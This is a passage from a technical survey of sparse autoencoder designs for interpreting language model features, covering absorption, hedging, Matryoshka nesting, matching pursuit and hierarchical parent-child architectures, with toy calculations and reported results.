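Here $S(x)$ is the small set of pieces present on input $x$, and $m_i(x)$ is a point on piece $i$'s shape. An ordinary concept is a piece whose shape is a straight ray. A tree restricts which pieces can occur together (*elephant* may appear only with *animal*), while a product lets them combine freely.

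A mixture of structures fits the present evidence better than any single one. A tree suits features such as Paris and France, but it can't represent both the decade and the last digit of a year without repeating one of them. Weekdays have a circular order but behave like separate states, so a continuous circle doesn't suit them. However, the comparison unfairly favors the mixture, because a model that allows all three structures can fit almost any set of features.

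It is also unclear how common each structure is. Engels and colleagues found only a few interpretable shapes, and they couldn't say whether few exist or their search missed the rest. Bhalla and colleagues present their formula as a working model and don't claim that networks follow it. A stricter comparison would fit a tree, a set of shapes and a mixture of the two to the same activations, and penalize the mixture for its extra flexibility.

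## Can ordering the features keep general and specific ones side by side?

Training an SAE for sparsity tends to damage its general features, and a researcher can't fit a tree or any other structure to features that the SAE has lost. One remedy is to order the features. The order can apply to the whole dictionary, so that the first features have to reconstruct the input without the later ones, or to how the SAE selects features on each input. Ordering the dictionary greatly reduces absorption, but it mixes a little of the specific concepts into the general features. Ordering the selection has improved reconstruction, but there is no good evidence so far that it reduces absorption in language models. Neither kind of order records which specific feature belongs under which general one, because that requires explicit links between parent and child.

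### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries, one inside another. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, divided 65,536 features in this way. The smallest dictionary consists of the first 2,048 features, the next of the first 6,144, and the fifth and last of all 65,536. Each has to reconstruct the activation vector without the features that come after it, and the loss adds up the errors:

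$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert x - \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i f_i \Big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of dictionary sizes. A sparsity penalty or a rule such as BatchTopK limits the number of active features as usual.

In the animal example, let the inner dictionary contain only the animal feature and the full dictionary both features. An elephant input has the vector $a + e$, and the two solutions compare as follows:

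| | Error of the inner dictionary | Error of the full dictionary | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Absorbed | 2 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary SAE's loss depends only on the last two columns, so absorption gives the lower loss. With the nested loss, absorption still uses one fewer active feature, but it adds 1 to the error because the inner dictionary outputs nothing for an elephant.

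A trace of absorption can survive. In the family of SAEs from the earlier proof, where $\delta$ runs from no absorption to full absorption, the inner dictionary returns $(1-\delta)a$ for an elephant. With a penalty of $\lambda$ times the activations in each dictionary, the loss on that input is

$$1 + \delta^2 + \lambda(3 - 2\delta)$$

which is lowest at $\delta = \lambda$. A penalty of 0.05 would thus lower the animal feature's activation on elephants from 1 to 0.95. In the flat SAE, any positive penalty favored full absorption.

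### Early features are not always general

The nested loss places features early if they remove a lot of error. How much error a feature removes depends on how strong its concept is and how often it occurs. So far, *animal* and *elephant* have had equal strength. If *elephant* were twice as strong, the best single direction for the inner dictionary would lie halfway between the two concepts. If it were stronger still, the inner feature would point more toward *elephant* than *animal*, even though three quarters of the animals are not elephants.

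Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their own model of parents and children. The argument that the innermost feature matches the parent needs an extra assumption, for example about how the data are centered. If it holds, nesting makes the children easier to lose in their model. A child feature is worth activating only while the penalty $\lambda$ per active feature is below $\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the scale of the child's own contribution. In the flat SAE, the limit is $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of children active at once, so it is twice as high when $k = 2$.

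The features are also ordered only by group. Shuffling the first 2,048 features among themselves leaves the loss unchanged, so each of the five groups is still a flat dictionary. The ordering protects a general feature from being absorbed by a more specific one only when the specific one is in a later group. If *animal* and *elephant* both end up in the first group, every reconstruction includes both, and nothing in the loss prevents *elephant* from absorbing *animal*.

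Bussmann and colleagues also tried choosing random boundaries for each batch, which would sometimes separate pairs of features that fixed boundaries always keep together. On Gemma-2-2B, random boundaries performed about as well as fixed ones, with slightly worse results on two tests. The number of dictionaries mattered somewhat more. Using three instead of five improved reconstruction but increased absorption, while using ten reduced absorption slightly but made the reconstructions noticeably less useful to the model.

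### From a toy tree to Gemma-2-2B

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on synthetic vectors built from a tree of 20 concepts in 20 dimensions, where a child concept could occur only with its parent. A standard SAE with 20 features showed absorption. The Matryoshka SAE's parent features stayed active alongside their children, and its feature directions matched the true concept directions with only slight mixing.

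They then trained SAEs on a four-layer language model that had learned from simple children's stories. A dictionary with 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In a dictionary with 1,000 features, the closest matching feature often failed to activate on those two names, which now had features of their own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features kept a complete female-words feature alongside the ones for Lily and Sue.

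The main comparison used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, 500 million tokens of text and six other SAE designs. At an L0 of 40, the results for first letters were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The design explains slightly less variance because it reduces absorption, which is one way to improve reconstruction at a fixed L0. When the researchers passed the reconstructions back into Gemma, the model predicted text about equally well with either SAE at higher L0 values. Training took about 50% longer with this design.

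Matryoshka features also worked better for some practical purposes. On 35 classification tasks on subjects such as professions, sentiment and programming languages, the best single Matryoshka feature consistently beat the best single BatchTopK feature. The researchers also tested concept erasure by switching off the features for one class and checking whether a classifier for that class failed while the classifiers for other classes kept working. Matryoshka SAEs did considerably better on this test than all six alternatives. They also led on spurious correlation removal, a measure that Chanin's audit rejected.

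Matryoshka SAEs also showed less evidence of combined features. Bussmann and colleagues trained meta-SAEs on the decoder directions of two dictionaries with 36,864 features each. The meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42% in the Matryoshka directions. As the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, Matryoshka SAEs held steady or improved on almost every measure, while other designs often got worse.

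The advantage didn't appear in models trained only on chess or Othello games, where the true properties of the board are known. Matryoshka SAEs matched the other designs at low L0 and did slightly worse at high L0. These models have only 512 dimensions, which may explain the drop at high L0. Even so, most of the improvements were found in one layer of one language model. None of the tests measures whether an early feature is active wherever a related later one is. A low absorption rate shows that the letter features have few exceptions, which is only part of what a hierarchy requires.

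### Feature hedging

The inner dictionary in the animal example has only one feature for both concepts, so it can lower its error by tilting that feature toward *elephant*. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) named this problem and showed that it arises when an SAE is too small for the concepts in its data and those concepts are correlated.

Suppose the animal feature has the direction $a + te$ and an activation of 1 on every animal. On animals other than elephants, it wrongly adds $te$, and on elephants it leaves out $(1-t)e$. The expected error of the inner dictionary is

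$$0.15\,t^2 + 0.05\,(1-t)^2$$

The faithful direction, with $t = 0$, gives an error of 0.05. The error is lowest, at 0.0375, when $t = 0.25$, the share of animals that are elephants. The inner dictionary would then reconstruct a zebra with a quarter of the elephant direction added.

The full dictionary pulls the other way. Its elephant feature can supply the missing $(1-t)e$ on elephants, but activations can't be negative, so it can't remove the unwanted $te$ from a zebra. That adds another $0.15\,t^2$ to the loss. If the two errors have equal weight, the best tilt is

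$$t = \frac{0.05}{0.15 + 0.15 + 0.05} = \frac{1}{7}$$

The tilt shrinks but doesn't disappear. It comes from the reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity. Since every elephant is an animal, the tilt doesn't make the feature active on any additional inputs, so a higher sparsity penalty doesn't remove it.

Hedging does less damage than absorption to a parent feature's label. The tilted feature is still active on every animal and only on animals, so the label "animal" remains correct. But if the encoder tilts along with the decoder, the feature's activation is too high on elephants. Using the feature's direction to steer a model toward animals in general would also push the model slightly toward elephants.

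Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with a single feature on two synthetic concepts to see when this happens. When the concepts were independent, the feature matched the first exactly. When the second occurred only with the first, in 20% of cases, the feature pointed about a quarter as strongly toward the second as toward the first. The calculation above gives 0.20, or 0.24 if the encoder can tilt too.

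Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. If the second concept was merely more common when the first was present, the feature still tilted toward it, though a high enough sparsity penalty prevented this. If the second concept was less common when the first was present, the feature tilted away from it, and the penalty didn't help. In both cases, an SAE with two features recovered the concepts perfectly.

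### Hedging in language models

The true concepts in a language model are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They took a trained SAE, added 64 new features and continued training. If the old features had been hedging, their directions should lose the part that the new features now cover. The *hedging degree* is the average length of the change in the old features' directions, measured along the new features' directions, minus the length expected for random directions. To exclude the effects of longer training, they compared the result with a copy of the original SAE trained for just as long without the new features. They examined only decoder directions because absorption, in the simple case, changes a parent's encoder but not its decoder.

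On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far worse in small dictionaries, particularly those with 4,096 features or fewer. It fell as dictionaries grew but had not reached zero at 65,536 features, the largest size tested. L0 and layer mattered much less. BatchTopK SAEs also hedged more than SAEs with the ordinary penalty, possibly because that penalty discourages some of the tilts between correlated concepts.

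In one case they added a single feature, which responded to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the largest component in the new feature's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly to link style sheets. This is what one would expect if the old feature had also been representing style sheets before the new one was added. But this is a single example, and a style sheet link isn't a kind of "rel" attribute in the way an elephant is a kind of animal.

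These results matter for Matryoshka SAEs because their inner dictionaries are small. Bussmann and colleagues' innermost dictionary has 2,048 features, well within the range where hedging was severe. The comparison isn't exact, because the larger dictionaries in the same SAE limit the tilt, as in the animal example. Chanin and colleagues didn't report a hedging degree for Matryoshka SAEs.

### Trading one fault against the other

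In the encoder, the two faults point in opposite directions. Absorption makes the animal feature subtract *elephant*, while hedging makes it add *elephant*. Chanin and colleagues therefore proposed a balanced Matryoshka SAE, which multiplies the loss of each nested dictionary by a weight $\beta$. With a weight of zero on every dictionary except the full one, this becomes an ordinary SAE, and with equal weights it is the standard Matryoshka design. In the animal example, the decoder's tilt for an inner weight $\beta$ is

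$$t = \frac{0.05\,\beta}{0.15 + 0.20\,\beta}$$

so lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 reduces the tilt from 1/7 to 1/16.

The researchers tested the idea on synthetic data with one parent and three children, each present in 15% of the cases where the parent was present. With an inner weight of 0.25, absorption and hedging nearly canceled out. When the children had different frequencies, 2%, 20% and 50%, no single weight worked for all three. At the best compromise, the parent feature showed slight hedging with the most common child and slight absorption with the rarest. They started training from the correct solution, so the test shows that balancing can preserve such a solution but not that training would find it.

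On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used five nested dictionaries, from 128 to 32,768 features, and set each one's weight to a fixed multiple of the next larger one's. With a multiple of 0.75, the innermost dictionary has a weight of 0.32. Over ten training runs for each setting, the 0.75 multiple did better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE at single-feature classification, concept erasure and avoiding splitting, and absorption remained low. Spurious correlation removal instead improved with higher multiples, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

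Bussmann and colleagues also tried unequal weights, in proportion to the number of features that each dictionary adds. The model's predictions from the reconstructions became about as good as with BatchTopK, but absorption increased, and they recommended equal weights. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because proportional weights are much more uneven. With the standard five dictionaries, the innermost would get only 1/17 of the weight of the largest. Reducing the inner dictionaries' weights may help as long as the reduction is mild enough to keep most of the protection against absorption.

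### Use in public releases

Google DeepMind has since used Matryoshka training in *Gemma Scope 2*, a major public set of SAEs (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). The set covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its dictionaries have between 16,000 and about a million features. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the SAEs use JumpReLU activations and an added Matryoshka loss. Google DeepMind (2025) said it chose the technique because it helps SAEs detect more useful concepts.

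McDougall and colleagues used the order to build SAEs that cover several layers at once, starting from the first features of each single-layer SAE. Their first attempt produced duplicates, because the first features in different layers often represented nearly the same concept. They fixed this by skipping features that closely matched one they had already chosen from an earlier layer.

A smaller release, *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, illustrates what ordering can preserve. One of its features for Gemma-2-2B responds, very noisily, to prepositions and subordinating conjunctions such as "of" or "because". These words occur with so many other concepts that absorption would probably break up the feature in an ordinary SAE. According to the release, hedging may have affected such features.

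The adoption of Matryoshka SAEs is weak evidence that the order of their features reflects the model's own concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee the same features across runs or levels of sparsity. Gemma Scope 2 also doesn't mark a general return to SAE research at Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had given fundamental work on such tools a lower priority.

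### Nesting sparsity levels instead

The name "Matryoshka SAE" also refers to a different design. Zaigrajew and colleagues (2025) used it for SAEs that they applied to CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same space. Their SAEs nest levels of sparsity rather than dictionaries of different sizes. Every reconstruction can draw on the whole dictionary, but some may use only a few features while others may use many.

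*HierarchicalTopK* applies the same principle to every level of sparsity up to a limit. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, ranked the features by their activation on each input and averaged the reconstruction errors for the top one, the top two, and so on up to the top $K$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in \text{top}_j} c_i f_i \Big\rVert_2^2$$

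On Gemma-2-2B, a single SAE trained with $K = 128$ reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs trained separately for particular sparsity levels. In an automated test, its features were almost as easy to interpret with 128 active as with 32. Computing the error at only every eighth level worked equally well.

This is useful for choosing L0 after training, but it is the wrong kind of nesting for keeping general features. On an elephant input, a faithful dictionary has an error of 1 with its best single feature and 0 with two. An absorbed elephant feature, pointing along $a + e$, brings the error to 0 by itself. The loss therefore rewards absorption, whereas nesting by dictionary size penalizes it. Balagansky and colleagues didn't measure absorption, so the strength of the effect in practice is unclear.

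### Matching pursuit

The SAEs described so far compute all their activations in one step. An MP-SAE chooses its features one at a time, using matching pursuit, an algorithm from signal processing. As *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, removing each feature's contribution before choosing the next steers the selection toward whatever remains unexplained. With directions of length one and any bias left out, the algorithm works as follows:

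1. Set the residual $r$ equal to the activation vector $x$.
2. Find the feature $j$ whose direction has the largest dot product with the residual.
3. Add the dot product $f_j \cdot r$ to the activation $c_j$.
4. Subtract the feature's contribution from the residual, so that $r$ becomes $r - (f_j \cdot r)\,f_j$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Suppose an elephant input is $1.2a + e$ and the dictionary is faithful. The SAE picks the animal feature first, with an activation of 1.2, because it has the larger dot product with the input. The elephant feature then accounts for the residual, $e$. If *elephant* were the stronger concept in that input, the SAE would pick it first, so the order of selection depends on strength in each input and doesn't determine which feature is more general.

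*From Flat to Hierarchical* introduced MP-SAEs as a way to capture conditionally orthogonal dictionaries, in which directions at different levels are perpendicular. Its Proposition 3.1 states that the new residual is perpendicular to the feature just chosen:

$$f_j \cdot \big(r - (f_j \cdot r)\,f_j\big) = f_j \cdot r - f_j \cdot r = 0$$

The proposition holds for any dictionary and any data, but it guarantees only that the residual is perpendicular to the most recently chosen direction. For example, with the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the input $(1, 1)$, the SAE picks $(0.6, 0.8)$ first and $(1, 0)$ second. This leaves a residual of $(0, -0.12)$, which overlaps with $(0.6, 0.8)$ again. A variant called orthogonal matching pursuit avoids this by recalculating all the activations after every choice. Costa and colleagues found that in practice their residuals were often nearly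 perpendicular to all the earlier choices too.

The SAE next selects the feature with the largest dot product with the residual. Even if the residual were perpendicular to every earlier feature, the new feature could still partly align with them. The algorithm also doesn't assign levels to features, although the definition of conditional orthogonality depends on those levels.

### A synthetic tree and vision-language models

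Costa and colleagues compared MP-SAEs with three other designs on a synthetic tree adapted from Bussmann and colleagues' test. The tree had 11 parent concepts, three of which had three children each. The researchers made the concepts' true directions conditionally orthogonal and varied how similar the directions within a level were.

The ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs reproduced the similarities within levels but mixed parents with their children through absorption. The Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children apart but gave siblings negative similarities that were absent from the data. Hedging would produce such negative similarities. If a parent feature includes 0.1 of each of its three mutually exclusive children, each child's feature has to cancel the 0.1 of the other two, and two such features have a cosine similarity of about −0.2. The MP-SAE recovered both kinds of structure when the similarity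 within levels was low or moderate. It did worse on both when that similarity was high, and as it rose further, the MP-SAE kept the levels separate but reproduced the similarities within them less accurately.

This is the best evidence that MP-SAEs can recover a hierarchy, but the data had exactly the geometry that suits them. It is uncertain whether real models have this geometry, because the right angles that Park and colleagues found also appeared among nonsense categories.

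Costa and colleagues tested MP-SAEs on real activations from four vision or vision-language models, including CLIP and DINOv2. In all four, MP-SAEs explained more variance than the other designs with the same number of active features (L0). Users can also choose L0 freely after training an MP-SAE, because each additional step never increases the error, whereas TopK SAEs sometimes got worse when they used more features than in training.

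The MP-SAE dictionaries as a whole contained more overlapping directions than those of ordinary SAEs, but the features active together on an input overlapped less. Costa and colleagues take this lower overlap as a sign of conditional orthogonality. The algorithm tends to produce it whatever the data, because once a feature has been subtracted, little remains for features with nearly the same direction to match.

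Costa and colleagues also looked in CLIP for features that respond to both images and text. They scored each feature by dividing its average activation on images by the sum of its averages on images and captions. A score of 1 means the feature responds only to images, and 0 only to text. Most features of ordinary SAEs scored near 0 or 1, even though CLIP learns to place matching images and captions near each other. Many MP-SAE features scored in between.

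They suggest that the first steps account for whatever is specific to images or text, leaving a residual that both share. The score can't confirm this, because it compares averages without matching images to their captions. A feature that responds to dogs in images and boats in captions could score 0.5. The experiment also doesn't show that MP-SAEs find parent and child features in CLIP, because a concept shared by images and text isn't a hierarchy.

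### Matching pursuit on a language model

An informal replication on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B tested MP-SAEs more directly by comparing them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. All three had the same dictionary size, about 32,000 features, and the same 300 million tokens of training text. The comparison covered L0 values of about 85 and 265. MP-SAEs again had the best reconstruction, and Matryoshka SAEs had the worst.

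However, MP-SAEs did worse than both alternatives on a collection of more than 140 classification datasets, whether the classifier used the single best feature or the best 16. Their absorption rate on SAEBench was much higher than that of BatchTopK SAEs, and Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest rate. Training took about a day instead of two hours, because each step of matching pursuit needs as much computation as an ordinary SAE's whole encoder. Fixing the number of steps made training more than three times faster without obvious harm. The replication covered only a few SAEs and was not presented as rigorous, but the differences in absorption were large.

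The animal example shows how this can happen. Suppose the dictionary contains the animal direction $a$ and an absorbed elephant direction, $(a+e)/\sqrt{2}$. On an elephant input, the dot products are 1 and 1.41, so the SAE selects the elephant feature, which reconstructs the whole input. On any other animal, they are 1 and 0.71, so it selects the animal feature. The absorbed dictionary takes one step for every animal, while the faithful one takes two for elephants. To switch off the animal feature on elephants, an ordinary SAE needs an encoder that differs from its decoder, but an MP-SAE can use a single set of directions because its features compete to be selected.

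The same arithmetic may explain why MP-SAEs succeeded on the synthetic tree. Its inputs contain few concepts, so if the SAE has enough steps for all of them, saving a step brings no benefit. A language model's activations probably contain more concepts than the SAE has steps, so each step that absorption saves can help reconstruct something else.

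## What happens when parent and child features are linked during training?

Ordering a dictionary can keep a general feature intact, but it doesn't record that *elephant* belongs under *animal*. Three architectures store such links in the SAE and use them during training. A link can guarantee that a child feature is active only when its parent is, but not that the two are related in meaning, which the SAE still has to learn.

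Two of the three architectures have nearly the same name. The H-SAE, with a hyphen, gives each general feature its own small SAE. The HSAE, without a hyphen, trains four complete SAEs of different sizes and links the features of each to those of the next. The third architecture, the Tree SAE, links features within a single dictionary. *Digging Deeper* (2026) calls its variant of the H-SAE a "HiSAE".

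### H-SAE: a small SAE under each general feature

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, started from the geometry that Park and colleagues had proposed, in which the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus whatever sets corgis apart from other dogs. An H-SAE has a top-level SAE for general features such as *dog*. Each top-level feature also has an *expert*, a much smaller SAE for its children. The H-SAE processes an activation vector $x$ in four steps:

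1. The top-level SAE keeps its 32 largest activations and sets the rest to zero.
2. For each active feature $j$, a matrix $\Pi_j^{\text{down}}$ reduces $x$ to a vector of four or eight numbers.
3. The feature's expert, which has 16 or 64 child features, keeps only the largest activation.
4. A second matrix, $\Pi_j^{\text{up}}$, turns the expert's output back into a full-length vector, which the H-SAE adds to the parent's contribution.

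The reconstruction is therefore

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in \text{top } 32} \Big( z_j d_j + \Pi_j^{\text{up}}\, \text{SAE}_j\big(\Pi_j^{\text{down}} x\big) \Big)$$

where $z_j$ and $d_j$ are the parent's activation and direction. An expert keeps one child because the design treats siblings as alternatives, like breeds of dog.

On an elephant input, the animal feature supplies $a$ and its expert supplies $e$. Only top-level features count toward the limit of 32, so the elephant child doesn't take a place from another top-level feature. Absorption helps a flat SAE because it saves one active feature. In an H-SAE, switching off *animal* on elephants would save nothing and would also switch off the elephant child.

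This protection applies only between a parent and its own children. The top-level SAE is an ordinary flat dictionary, so it can still learn a second elephant feature that absorbs *animal*.

The experts add many features but little computation, because only 32 experts run on each input. With 16,384 top-level features and 16 children each, an H-SAE has 262,144 child features. Gemma-2-2B's activation vectors have 2,304 entries, so the top-level encoder needs about 37.7 million multiplications per vector. Running 32 experts in four dimensions adds about 0.6 million, or 1.6%. A flat SAE with the same total number of features would need 17 times as many multiplications as the top-level encoder. The experts do require more memory, making the H-SAE about five times as large as its top-level SAE alone.

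The main part of the loss has two terms:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + 0.1\,\lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{top}} \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{\text{top}}$ is the reconstruction without the experts. The second term gives the top-level features a reason to represent something themselves instead of only choosing which experts run. It works like the nested loss of a Matryoshka SAE, with a much smaller weight on the general features. Muchane and colleagues also added a small sparsity penalty and a penalty that discourages one top-level feature's output from activating another.

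### What the H-SAE experiments found

Muchane and colleagues ran Wikipedia articles in many languages through Gemma-2-2B and collected a billion activation vectors from layer 20. Across a range of dictionary sizes, H-SAEs reconstructed these vectors more accurately than TopK SAEs with the same number of top-level features. Replacing Gemma's activations with H-SAE reconstructions also degraded the model's predictions less than using TopK SAE reconstructions.

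The comparison favors the H-SAE, which can use 32 child features in addition to its 32 top-level features, while the TopK SAE uses 32 features in all. Some of the improvement may come from having more active features rather than from the hierarchy. Muchane and colleagues also claim that an H-SAE with 64 children per expert matches a standard SAE with a quarter of the compute. They say this standard SAE has 32 features, which is probably a slip, so it is unclear which two models they compared.

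H-SAEs had less absorption than standard SAEs on the first-letter test, and their absorption grew more slowly as the dictionary got larger. A second test checked for duplicate features, such as separate ones for a French and an English full stop. The researchers translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, and compared the eight most active features on the last token of each version. For English and French, an average of 3.8 of the eight matched in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the standard SAE. The H-SAE averaged about 0.7 to 0.9 more matches across all six pairs of languages.

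The evidence that child features are more specific than their parents consists of examples. A feature for marriage has children for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. A feature for airports has children for American airports, the size of an airport and the word "airport". A feature for the San Francisco Bay Area has a child for Stanford. Muchane and colleagues published hundreds of such examples and avoided automated interpretability scores, which earlier work had found misleading. They did not estimate what share of the links make sense.

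Many active children may contribute almost nothing, because an expert always keeps its largest activation, even when no child fits the input. Muchane and colleagues also trained H-SAEs on Gemma's output vectors, each of which belongs to one word and is easy to check. For "Chicago", one of these H-SAEs activated a top-level feature for large cities at 0.41. The child its expert kept responds mainly to Madrid, Barcelona and Tucson, and its activation was below 0.01. The researchers report that the child is only weakly active in most cases, and that strong activations tend to be the relevant ones. Counting active children would therefore overstate how rich the hierarchy is.

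Muchane and colleagues used the output vectors for their ablations too, and judged the results by eye. Neither of the two extra penalties made an obvious difference to the features. The features had coherent meanings only when they whitened the vectors first, as Park and colleagues had done. The main experiment on layer 20 didn't use whitening. Muchane and colleagues suggest that measuring error by something other than ordinary distance might make features much easier to interpret.

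### HSAE: four dictionaries that train together

In an H-SAE, a child adds detail to its parent. In an HSAE, the children together replace the parent. Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, trained four JumpReLU SAEs at once, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features. Each SAE is a level of the hierarchy and has to reconstruct the whole activation vector without the others. A feature can have one parent in the next smaller SAE, and the loss compares that parent $p$ with the sum of its children:

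$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{link}}(x) = \Big\lVert c_p f_p - \sum_{j \in \text{children}(p)} c_j f_j \Big\rVert_2^2$$

The full loss is the sum of the four SAEs' ordinary losses plus 0.01 times the link losses of all the parents.

Suppose the smaller SAE has an *animal* feature, and the next one splits it into *elephant* and *other animals*. On a zebra, the parent and the *other animals* child both output $a$, so the link loss is zero. On an elephant, the *elephant* child outputs $a + e$. In a single dictionary, an elephant direction that includes $a$ would be a symptom of absorption, but here the link loss encourages it. This doesn't harm the *animal* feature, because the smaller SAE has no elephant feature that could fire in its place.

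The link loss on elephants is 1. One parent direction can't match two children that point in different directions, so some link loss always remains. Tilting the parent a quarter of the way from $a$ toward $a + e$ lowers the average link loss. This is the same tilt as in feature hedging, and it also lowers the parent's own reconstruction error. HSAE parents are therefore likely to hedge, particularly in the smallest SAE.

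Luo and colleagues strengthened the links by random swapping. During training, each parent has a 5% chance of being replaced by the sum of its children when its SAE reconstructs the input. If the children aren't a good substitute, the reconstruction gets worse. (The printed formula keeps the parent 5% of the time and swaps it otherwise, which appears to be a mistake.)

The links are updated every 5,000 training steps. Each feature's parent is the feature in the next smaller SAE with the most similar encoder direction. The 20% of features with the weakest matches get no parent, to keep unusual features out of families where they don't belong. Comparing decoder directions or co-activation instead gave almost the same results.

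### How well the HSAE links hold

Luo and colleagues trained the HSAE on 100 million activation vectors from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of about 50 for each SAE. One resulting tree starts with a feature for references to time. That feature's children separate days from longer periods, and the next level separates "today" and "tonight" from the word "day" and from parts of the day such as morning.

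To measure the links, the researchers predicted that a parent would be active whenever at least one of its children was, and counted how often this prediction was wrong. They compared the HSAE with four separately trained SAEs of the same sizes, whose features they linked afterwards by the same rule, and with several altered versions of the HSAE:

| Training method | Parent-child mismatch |
|---|---|
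| Separate SAEs, linked afterwards | 36.1 |
| HSAE without the link loss | 29.7 |
| HSAE with links fixed early in training | 24.2 |
| HSAE with a parent for every feature | 24.0 |
| HSAE with at most two children per parent | 22.8 |
| HSAE without random swapping | 22.2 |
| Full HSAE | 21.3 |

The link loss matters far more than the swapping. The full HSAE's mismatch is about 41% lower than the separate SAEs', and the gap is equally large at L0 values of 80 and 100. Luo and colleagues infer from the two-child result that concepts in language models naturally split in more than two ways, but a difference of 1.5 is weak support for this. Part of the benefit of leaving some features without a parent is automatic, because dropping the weakest matches removes the children most likely to be active at the wrong time.

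Many of the remaining links still fail. When a child feature in the HSAE was active, its parent was active only 76.9% of the time, compared with 66.2% for the SAEs linked after training. Both figures are far above chance, since a random feature from the smallest SAE would be active on only about 2.4% of inputs. The HSAE's rate was similar in two other layers of Gemma-2-2B, but in layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, another small language model, it was only 34.7%, compared with 30.9% for the SAEs linked after training. Luo and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method causes these failures or whether some of the activations aren't hierarchical.

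They also had a language model, Qwen3-Max, judge 5,000 linked pairs of features using examples of text that activated each feature. It found a parent-child relationship more often in the HSAE than in the separate SAEs. They asked only whether such a relationship existed, not which feature was the parent, so the test can't detect links that run in the wrong direction.

The texts that activate sibling features also formed neighboring clusters in two-dimensional maps of the activations. Luo and colleagues see this as a sign that the hierarchy is present in Gemma's own activations. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the method classes features as siblings when their encoder directions resemble the same parent.

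Linking parent and child features reduced quality only slightly. On SAEBench, the HSAE's largest dictionary explained 71.0% of the variance, against 71.2% for a separate SAE of the same size, and its features were about as easy to interpret. Absorption fell by half, with the HSAE scoring 0.922 and the separate SAE 0.844 on a test where higher is better. At 2,048 features, the HSAE scored slightly worse, with 0.983 against 0.988.

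Luo and colleagues did not design the HSAE to reduce absorption, and they don't establish why it does. The link loss may explain it. Suppose a small SAE has a feature for words that start with S, which is active on "short". In the next SAE, a feature for "short" might include the S direction, leaving the other S features inactive. If the "short" feature has a different parent, the S parent's children would sum to zero on that word, and the link loss would penalize the difference between the parent and that sum. Small dictionaries have less absorption, so the links could give larger ones some of this advantage.

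### Parents that are active but unrelated

Two features can always be active together without being meaningfully linked. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tree SAE* that activation coverage, the usual test for a parent and child, is necessary but accepts many false pairs.

One of their examples is a feature that was active on 20% of all tokens. They call it a "PCA feature" because it points nearly along the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. They found no meaning in the tokens that activated it, yet most of the interpretable features had perfect coverage with it. If coverage alone determined parents, this feature would be the parent of much of the dictionary.

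False parents can also be narrower features. Another feature responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". It had three children by coverage, two of which responded to narrower cases in similar contexts. The third responded to political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". It counted as a child because the time feature was weakly active on these words, and coverage includes any activation above zero.

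Both examples come from Tree SAEs, which can force a child to be inactive unless its parent is active, so the architecture may have produced the perfect coverage. But Cao and colleagues also found the problem in a Matryoshka feature, which had two children with coverage of about 0.98, one of them unrelated to the parent.

They therefore added a *reconstruction condition*, which requires both features to point toward the child concept. The score for a parent $p$ and child $c$ is

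$$S(p, c) = \min\big(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\big)$$

where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the features' decoder directions and $d_c^*$ is the "true" direction of the child concept. To estimate $d_c^*$, the researchers trained a linear probe to separate the tokens that activate the child from all other tokens. The PCA feature had a low score with each of the ten children they examined. The time feature scored well with its two related children and poorly with the political one.

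The condition isn't enough without coverage. When the researchers trained a probe for a feature that responds to "Monday", a feature for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the probe more closely than the time feature did. "Mon" and "Monday" share letters, but the prefix feature isn't active on all the tokens where the "Monday" feature is, so checking coverage rules it out and keeps the time feature.

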